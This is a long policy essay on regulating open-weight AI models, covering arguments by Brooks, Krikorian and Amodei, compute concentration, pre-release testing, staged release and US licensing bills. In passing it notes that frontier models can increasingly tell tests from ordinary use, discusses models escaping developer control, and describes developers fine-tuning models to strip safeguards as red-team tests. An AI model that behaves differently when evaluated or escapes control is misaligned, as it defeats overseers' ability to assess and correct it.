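Ben Brooks used to run public policy at Stability AI, a developer of open image models. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he makes the narrower argument that precautionary rules burden open developers more than closed ones, even when the rules apply to both. If a law makes developers liable for harm that other people cause with modified versions of their models, a closed developer can limit that harm because it controls hosting. An open developer can't, so its surest way to avoid liability is not to publish. Licensing and export controls have a similar effect, since a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can more easily show who is using it.

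Many of these laws exempt models trained cheaply or with little compute. Brooks thinks this only postpones the problem, because an open model that outgrows the exemption becomes subject to all the duties at once. Its developer then has no clear way to comply, because the standards of reasonable care are based mostly on what closed developers do.

The obvious reply to Brooks is that regulation burdens open developers more because open models carry more risk. He accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, and any law aimed at irreversible releases will fall mainly on the people who make them. His argument works better against vague rules than strict ones, because a vague rule can deter publication without anyone having to show that it is justified.

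LeMagIT reports that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former White House adviser, wrote on X in July 2026 that the government didn't need to ban Chinese open models. He said each agency could issue informal guidance, with little justification, and the resulting uncertainty would make regulated companies back away. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that making policy by deliberately creating doubt undermines the rule of law. He accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Within ten days of Ball's post, OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights.

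Brooks would permit powerful open models by default. He would restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures could not reduce, and he wants that decision to consider both the size of the estimated risk and how certain the estimate is. He would accept mandatory outside testing before release, with the results shared with bodies such as CAISI and AISI. He wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. For hacking, that claim is harder to defend after AISI's 2026 tests, in which open models completed several stages of a simulated network attack.

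### Krikorian on sequestering AI

Raffi Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, asks whether Washington can control AI in the way it wants to. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter and whose strategy centers on open-source AI, as its *Owners, not renters* explains. He thinks the US government sees AI first as a national security asset and so tries to restrict access to it, while China lowers barriers so that the rest of the world will adopt Chinese technology.

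He expects sequestration to fail to stop the people it is aimed at. A developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and he thinks the people the US government fears were never customers. Most companies that publish frontier-class weights are also beyond the government's reach. Restrictions would then bind American users and developers while foreign adversaries kept using other models. The US government's export controls of June 2026 affected American users in this way by taking two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks.

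Krikorian is right about the foreign developers but overstates the point about customers. According to Shivam, Anthropic has disclosed that attackers in a state-linked spying campaign used Claude Code, its programming tool. Cutting such users off delays them and may deprive them of a better model, even if they can switch to an open one.

He also thinks control over AI is moving away from the weights. From the same open model, one developer can build a telephone scam and another a nurse's advice line. The difference is the software around the model, which he calls the harness. It determines what the model can access, remember and do. A company whose records and working habits are tied to one lab's harness has little use for a free model from elsewhere. Krikorian compares such companies to farmers who own their tractors but need the manufacturer's permission to use the software. He advises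 developers to build on open harnesses, store accumulated data in portable formats and keep a second model ready. He supports the letter, so it is a substantial concession that publishing weights spreads only part of the control.

### Weights without compute

The main objection to the case for openness is that downloading a model does not give people the very large data centres needed to train the next frontier model or to serve the current one to millions of users. The owners of those data centres may therefore stay dominant however many weights are public.

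The best-known version of this argument is *Open (For Business)*, by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023). A course summary from Aalborg University lists the obstacles they see even for the most open systems, including concentrated compute and the cost of preparing data. In a passage quoted in Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open*, they also say that large companies gain from openness because outside developers improve the models without pay while the companies keep control of the infrastructure. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says such an open-weight release has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it".

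Even a leading closed developer depends on data-centre owners. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, signed the open letter that Anthropic refused to sign, and it can sell computing power to whichever side prevails.

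Revenue is concentrated too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Krikorian, using a Mozilla report, estimates that open models now do about a third of the world's AI work and earn about 4% of the revenue. These figures come from different studies, so they don't establish a trend, but in both, open models' share of revenue is far below their share of use. Customers benefit from the low prices behind this gap, but open developers have less money for their next training run and may have to rely on a richer business or a government to pay for it.

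But the objection is stronger for training models than for running them. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it suspended new subscriptions within 48 hours, according to Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners*. Once Moonshot later published the weights, other hosts could serve the customers it had turned away. Customers of an open-weight model can switch hosts if one refuses or overcharges them, whereas customers of a closed model can do so only if the developer allows it. Open weights therefore weaken the developer's control over users, even if they don't reduce the power of data-centre owners. How well this protects users depends on how many independent hosts there are, and a government with authority over most of them could still cut people off.

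Some defenders of openness want to do without large data centres. Howard suggested in 2023 that gamers could pool their graphics cards to train open models, much as volunteers had lent their computers to scientific projects. The Liberman brothers, in Fortune (2026), propose an open network to which anyone can contribute chips. They have built one, called Gonka, so they have a product to promote. They designed it for running models, which leaves the harder problem of training them unsolved. Models as large as Kimi K3 are also poorly suited to scattered home computers, so smaller ones are a better prospect.

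The letter's signatories make a more conventional proposal to expand access to compute for startups and researchers. Konwinski's complaint that universities can barely obtain frontier-scale computing shows why this matters to people outside the large companies. The signatories don't say how much money is needed or who should pay. Several of them would supply the chips or the data centres, so the proposal would also serve their business interests.

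Cheaper compute would not spread control if the people who received it kept their models closed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* therefore argues that a shared compute programme also has to cover the resulting weights and the training data. Its clearest example is BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022. A programme large enough to train a frontier model would need far more chips, and somebody would have to decide which applicants received them.

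## The case for testing every capable model and letting the results decide

Supporters of restriction and defenders of openness both argue about who should hold powerful models. A third group would regulate each model by what it can do, regardless of who made it or how they plan to release it. Developers would submit every sufficiently capable model to tests for dangerous abilities and could publish the weights of any that passed.

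Testing appeals to people who find the other two positions too sweeping. Most open models can't help anyone build a weapon, so a general restriction would sacrifice a lot and prevent little. But a general right to publish would also cover the first model that can help someone build one. A regulator with a good test could tell that model from the others without judging whether Moonshot or Meta is trustworthy.

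The idea is older than the dispute over Kimi K3. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications and information policy, had recommended that the government define which models need testing before their developers publish the weights. American practice in 2026 is nearly the opposite. The White House finished a voluntary review framework in August but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press attributes the omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a startup group.

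### Amodei's statement for Anthropic

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for testing in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry's open letter. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether models are published hardly matters to this danger, since the most dangerous one may be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He worries less that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning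 that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may carry more of these lesser risks because developers lose control of published weights.

He argues that a ban on business use would address neither danger, because it would not affect a secret military model and people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He proposes instead to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He says that whether open models pose an extra risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

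Amodei would also use tests before release to settle his disagreement with the open letter. Its signatories suggest that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, partly because it helps defenders (Microsoft, 2026). Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where he shares Hendrycks and colleagues' fear that attackers have the advantage. Tests can settle only part of this, because they can show what an attacker could do with a model but not how many defenders would use it or how quickly a country could distribute a vaccine.

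Amodei also doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails testing. If its developer may not publish it, the rule bans some open models, though not open weights as a category. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that lawmakers can't avoid such bans, because a law that lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it, can't also deal with catastrophic risks.

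### Whether the tests would favour closed developers

According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks and other critics say scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to hold back competitors. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos accuses Anthropic of using its models' hacking abilities to justify wider controls on release, although he got similar results from open models. AI Central argues that Amodei's measures match Anthropic's commercial position, since chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment in training.

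Amodei replies that he opposes a ban, that it would protect American AI companies from competition, and that such protection has never been his goal. That is a good answer to the accusation that he wants a ban, but it doesn't address the suspicion that testing itself would favour Anthropic.

Brooks's complaint about rules that weigh more heavily on open developers also applies to testing, because only closed developers can count on their safeguards staying in place. Tse and colleagues accept this unequal burden in their November 2026 framework, and would treat an open model as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one. Two equally capable models could therefore go through the same process, and only the closed one would reach the market.

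Their reasoning is sound, because what people can do with a model depends partly on how they get it. But it means that the law has to consider how a model is released, and that even an honest test would favor closed developers. A regulator could treat open and closed models alike by testing them all without safeguards, which would also account for the risk that closed weights are stolen. Some of the best closed models might fail that test.

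### Releasing a model in steps

A pass or fail result gives a regulator only two choices. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose more. They object that each developer now makes these decisions for itself. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological and other mass-casualty weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks aren't equivalent to Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so R1 may not have been as dangerous.

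Under their scheme, most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, after applying much as they now do for medical records from UK Biobank. Other researchers could use and study the model in a sandbox, an environment that doesn't give them the weights. The authors accept that some models might never qualify for open release.

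To make a model more open, a developer would give credible evidence that it could manage the risks. One suitable form is a "safety case", which sets out precise claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues don't supply the thresholds. In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they expect the rules to range from voluntary standards to binding law.

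The vetted download is the weakest step because the weights can leak, as LLaMA's did. A sandbox avoids this because users don't download the weights.

Tse and colleagues offer similar options, citing *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The report examined other ways to pursue the aims of open-source release. Staged release, access for vetted auditors and controlled downloads keep many of the benefits, such as outside scrutiny, without the full risk.

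The November framework gives a fuller account of the evidence. An assessor considers four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much is tolerable. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year but not another, depending on how good the defences of hospitals and power companies are. The assessor then places the model in one of three zones.

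| Zone | Finding | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have maliciously modified | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Releases in stages, restricts access, or offers the model through an API while the assessment continues |
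| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biological or cyber attack | Suspends or postpones release |

Testers have to attack the model as someone misusing it would, by retraining it, editing its weights or merging it with other models. They also compare it with existing tools to find its marginal risk, the danger its release would add. Models more capable than the best closed ones get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while those well below that level need only a simplified evaluation.

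The developer makes most of these judgments, as Z.ai did when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. The framework relies on a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each of the four factors, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. It also omits loss of control from its list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues, who worry about a model that nobody can switch off, would consider that a serious gap.

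### Open models in return for antitrust protection

Tiered schemes specify when a developer may publish. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes requiring publication in exchange for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Leading American developers want Congress to grant this protection so that they can work together against threats such as theft and distillation. A developer that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed an independent risk evaluation.

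The paper's aim is to win back users from Chinese developers, whose models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. American releases are irregular, so businesses can't plan around them. With regular releases, hosts would compete to serve American models and bring the price down towards the cost of computing. The paper acknowledges that the target is narrow, because the models have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away the developers' intellectual property.

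*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal: require large developers to publish small, less capable "analog" models so that outsiders can do safety research. These models would be distilled from the developers' biggest systems and trained in a similar way. Evaluators could probably approve them more easily, but they would also win fewer customers from Qwen or Kimi.

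The bargain works only if developers need the protection. Some evidence suggests they do. Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, they used only models they had already released, possibly because they feared scrutiny from regulators. But antitrust officials are doubtful. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety.

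If Kanter is right, Congress would be offering developers protection they largely have already, and few would publish a valuable model to get it. Protection would be worth more for agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which Mondaq points out the existing policy on sharing cyber threat information doesn't necessarily cover. These agreements are also the most likely to harm customers.

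A schedule also puts pressure on the evaluator. If the model fails its tests as a release date approaches, the developer has to miss the date or publish a weaker model. The weaker model would be the sensible choice, but it might not beat the Chinese competition that the scheme is meant to meet.

### Models that change after the test

The main difficulty for all these proposals is that a tester examines one version of a model on one date, while other people can keep improving published weights for years. As Toh and Jain warned, the result doesn't carry over to modified versions, which are too numerous to check one by one. By the Manhattan Institute's count, Hugging Face hosts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that hosting sites already struggle to find models that break their content rules, and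 that testing what each model could do after tampering takes a lot of compute.

Testers can anticipate some modifications by making them first. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without guardrails have since appeared, but OpenAI had tested for roughly that kind of modification. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar exercise by the American developer Thinking Machines, which trained variants of its open model Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking. The variants provided no help beyond what existing open models already offered.

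Comparing each release with existing open models lets every developer truthfully report that its model adds little risk, even while the total risk keeps rising. Tse and colleagues recognise this and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They also want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, architecture or tools. This works for changes the developer makes, but nobody has to tell the developer about changes that other people make.

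Testers also can't use methods that nobody has invented yet. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 60 on a scale of dangerous ability when testers push it as hard as they can, and society can tolerate 80. Outsiders' improvements add 10 points a year to the model's score, while better defences raise the tolerable level by 5. The model passes the test but becomes too dangerous after four years. If outsiders add 20 points a year, it becomes too dangerous after 16 months, and if defences improve faster than the model, it never does. A regulator therefore has to forecast both rates of change as well as measure the model.

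Delay makes the forecast easier because testers can apply newer methods to the same model. If the regulator waits a year, they might find that the model's score has risen from 60 to 80, with the tolerable level now at 85, and refuse publication with four months to spare. Waiting can also postpone the date at which the published model becomes too dangerous, but only if defenders use the time well. Thinking Machines cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences.

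Writing in AI Frontiers, even Brooks accepts that risks behind the frontier are better understood than risks at the frontier. That is a good reason for a short delay before release, but a long delay would lose its value if another developer published an equivalent model first.

Releasing a model in steps helps because the developer can reverse every step before the weights are published. The most useful step is probably hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. The provider learns how outsiders change the model and can still cut off anyone who misuses it. Thinking Machines recommends this step and sells a service of this kind, Tinker, but admits it hasn't worked out what evidence should justify moving from one step to the next. Some people who intend to misuse a model would also avoid a monitored service and wait for the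 weights.

A developer might instead publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Amodei mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. Tse and colleagues describe work of this kind, in which developers confine selected capabilities to modules they can withhold at release, but say researchers have shown it only at small scale. Thinking Machines cautions that a model that reasons well might infer the missing knowledge.

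Releasing a model in stages or delaying its release lets a regulator learn more before making an irreversible decision, but that decision still depends on predicting what other people will do with the model. The sensible response is to leave a safety margin and widen it when the prediction is less certain, as Tse and colleagues do by setting lower thresholds for open models.

### Who does the testing

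The regulator also has to trust whoever writes the tests, sets the pass mark and runs them. When developers do this themselves, the public often has to take their word for the result. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* argues that cooperation between developers is also a problem, because a company that helps set a threshold can influence whether a competitor's model clears it.

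A government tester has less reason to favour one company, but it may lack staff or authority. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed US framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could proceed if it missed the evaluation deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. The institute thinks government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. Axios reports that Anthropic has gone further and proposed a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration.

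A tester has less discretion than an official who decides which companies deserve to hold frontier models. It can publish its criteria, and once the weights are public, other people can repeat the tests. This check is weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, because nobody can safely publish a detailed test of whether a model helps to make a pathogen. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes could work with intelligence agencies and use classified data, which would improve the tests but prevent outsiders from checking them. Even an honest tester can be wrong, since Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models can increasingly tell tests from ordinary use.

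Testing also doesn't settle who should hold the models that fail. A regulator using tests doesn't have to choose who holds the models that pass, but the most dangerous models go unpublished and stay with whoever trained them. Howard's objection to giving insiders sole use of such models still applies in full.

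## How a licensing regime would work

Testing leaves the most dangerous models with whoever trained them. A licensing regime is meant to address this by setting conditions for the holder as well as the model. It makes an activity illegal without prior permission. Legislators must decide what triggers the requirement, how applicants qualify, who rules on applications, what happens to people who proceed without permission, and where refused applicants can appeal.

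This would be stricter than the approach governments have mostly taken. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but an emerging consensus now favours a lighter duty for developers to adopt and publish a safety framework.

### Where a government could require permission

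A government could require permission at any of five points between buying a chip and using a finished model. The table gives a plausible design for each.

| Activity | Trigger | Conditions | Regulator | Sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting compute | Number of chips, or amount of calculation rented | Identity checks, secure sites, reports on where the chips are | Export-control office | Refusal of chips, fines, prison | Mostly inside the agency |
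| Training | Planned calculation above a threshold | Risk assessment, containment, human oversight | AI regulator | Order to stop, fines | Court |
| Storing weights | Holding a model above a threshold | Computer security, staff vetting, a log of copies | AI regulator or security agency | Order to secure or delete copies, fines | Agency, then court |
| Release | Plan to publish weights or sell access | Safety tests, including tests of altered versions if the weights will be public | AI regulator | Blocking order, fines | Court |
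| Advanced use | Request for a restricted capability | Proof of identity and purpose, logging | Usually the developer today | Loss of access | Usually only the developer |

Renting enough compute to train a frontier model is hard to hide. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per Nvidia H100 chip, a reasonable figure for training, a run of 10²⁶ operations occupies about 32,000 chips for three months, and a cloud company will notice a customer of that size. Running a finished model takes far less compute. Someone who had stripped the safeguards from Kimi K3 could run it on the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends, and renting them would look like an ordinary commercial order. Controls on compute are therefore much better at catching people who train frontier models than people who misuse them.

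Requiring a license to train lets the regulator act before there is a model to steal or publish. But the regulator can't test the model at that stage, so it has to judge the developer's plans. It also needs a compute threshold for deciding which training runs require a license, and the usual ones are dated. American rules have often used 10²⁶ operations, while the EU uses 10²⁵. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both fall below the American threshold and only GPT-5 exceeds the European one, although the two models are almost equally capable.

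A licence to store weights can last as long as the model does, which suits a closed developer whose servers will be a target for years. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the same security conditions make sense only until release, because anyone can download the weights afterwards. The decision on whether to permit release is therefore the regulator's last chance to keep the weights from the public.

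Licences for advanced use would apply to individual customers. An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must already register with the federal government, and the FBI checks the people who will handle it. A similar scheme for AI would let a public body, instead of OpenAI or Anthropic, decide which researchers may use a model's most dangerous capabilities. The scheme would stop working once somebody published the model's weights, because people could then run the model without a licence.

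### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States came close to licensing compute across most of the world. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was to run it.

The rule put countries in three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 close allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get practically none. Most other countries faced a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, though orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year didn't count towards it.

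A data-centre operator could avoid the national cap by becoming a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS had approved in advance. A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply once and then build in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies based elsewhere, except in embargoed countries, could apply for approval country by country, with limits that rose to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s.

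Approved operators' computer security had to match FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Operators also had to protect their buildings, screen staff and suppliers, and report to BIS. Violators faced the penalties of ordinary export law, which include up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Rejected applicants could appeal within the Commerce Department but had little recourse in court, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review.

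The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a leading closed model privately to a company in China, but not to publish the weights online, where the same company could download them. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. That judgement was defensible when the best open models were weaker, but it meant that even the strictest American attempt to control where AI is located let developers decide whether to publish their models.

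On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule is still a useful model for writing a compute licence, but because it was not enforced, it provides no evidence about whether approved operators would have kept to their conditions.

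### Checks on cloud customers

Someone who can't buy chips can rent them, so a licence for buying chips needs matching checks on cloud customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power. It would have required them to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to establish whether the customer or the account's real owner was foreign. The same requirements would have applied to companies that resold their services abroad.

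For AI, the proposal required providers to report any foreign customer's order that could produce a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department could then restrict or forbid dealings with particular customers or countries. Banks have long worked under similar "know your customer" rules. The department had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration left office.

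A dishonest customer can get around such checks by dividing a training run between providers so that none sees the whole, renting from a foreign company outside the rule, or using an intermediary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped to provide restricted chips to China. A check on the account holder's name would probably have found an apparently legitimate company, so the supplier would have needed to know who owned Megaspeed and who was using its machines.

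The checks would still make secret training harder, without requiring anyone to judge what a model can do. They also give a regulator a list of large customers, which it would need to enforce a licence for training.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier AI, but by December 2026 it had several serious drafts. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer, a newsletter that plainly favours strong rules. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would give the government a weaker version of that power.

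| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Senator Schiff | Rep. Trahan | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Anthropic |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Evaluators who register with Commerce |
| Condition for release | Prior approval | No binding federal safety standard | Government safety standards | No prior approval |
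| Who can block a model | Commerce regulator | Commerce regulator | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| State AI laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Overrides some |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime for releases. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

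They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it would cover models that a company uses only internally. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require the developer to keep people in charge of its research. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would also create civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

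The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open models stay four to eight months behind, they will match today's best closed models well before then.

#### Who would be covered

The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July applied to anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The total included operations used in any later substantial modification. The bill also defined higher tiers for developers that had spent more on AI over the previous three years.

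Anthropic prefers a test that combines model size with the developer's finances. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the company's June framework, on which the draft builds, covers only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. This spares universities and startups, but a company that gives its models away may earn very little from them. If it also trained them cheaply, as several Chinese developers have, it could publish a near-frontier model without meeting the test.

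The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Those operators would have to be able to shut their systems down, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. An operator cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, so the duty would amount to a ban on publishing any covered system. But read literally, the bill would not cover a newly published model, because the model would have earned nothing the year before.

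#### What harm would justify blocking a model

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The potential harm must exceed $1 billion in damage, or include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

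The July text of the FRONTIER Act used the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but required only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). This difference is important for open weights. A regulator can watch a closed model and ask for its suspension when harm is close. With an open model, the regulator has to act before publication, even though the model might not contribute to an attack until a year later. A judge who took "imminent" strictly would then refuse an order before publication, which is the only time it could work.

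#### The role of a judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would petition the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and a judge would decide. No other federal agency could suspend the model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has a reason to want this protection, since the federal government forced it to withdraw its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

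Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department would already have had to prove a risk of mass harm, which a judge could hardly ignore, but the wording still favours the developer.

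Senate negotiators were discussing a different arrangement in September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that companies would be able to go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block a model, though the exact division of power was still undecided.

Whether a judge rules before or after the government acts matters less for a closed model, because the company can restore or withdraw it later, but it is decisive for an open model. If the government must win in court before a block takes effect, the developer can publish the model while the case is pending, unless the judge issues a temporary order. If the block takes effect immediately, an official's mistake delays a harmless model until the developer wins an appeal. Delay hurts the developer in a fast-moving market, but the block can be reversed. A rule for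 open weights should therefore let a short block take effect at once and require the government to justify it to a judge within days.

Anthropic's position has also changed since the leak. The company promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". In an outline published on 30 November, Amodei asked for independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also suggested a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

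#### What the bills would mean for open weights

Hashim and colleagues don't discuss open weights in their comparison, and neither the announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor the legal summary of Anthropic's draft mentions them. Each scheme's effect on open-weight release follows from how the scheme works, and much would depend on definitions.

The MONITOR Act would affect open releases most directly, if its definition of release includes publishing weights. Under the SAFE AI Act, a model would have to meet government standards before anyone deployed it. The effect on open releases would depend mainly on whether the government sets those standards on the assumption that outsiders will remove the safeguards. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If this liability covered copies running on other people's machines,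 publishing a capable model would become a serious financial risk. Brooks warned about this kind of liability in 2025.

The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding safety standard, so an open developer would mainly face evaluation and a possible blocking order. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could publish unless the government first won in court.

One bill, the China FIREWALL Act, names open-weight models, but it restricts their use rather than their release. It would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

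#### Other regulators, and a licence for the company

What a licensing regime does well is likely to depend on which agency runs it. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models for up to 30 days before release, extendable by another 30. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill, from 2025, that would have required Energy Department testing above a compute threshold. The Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but neither works as openly as a civilian regulator could.

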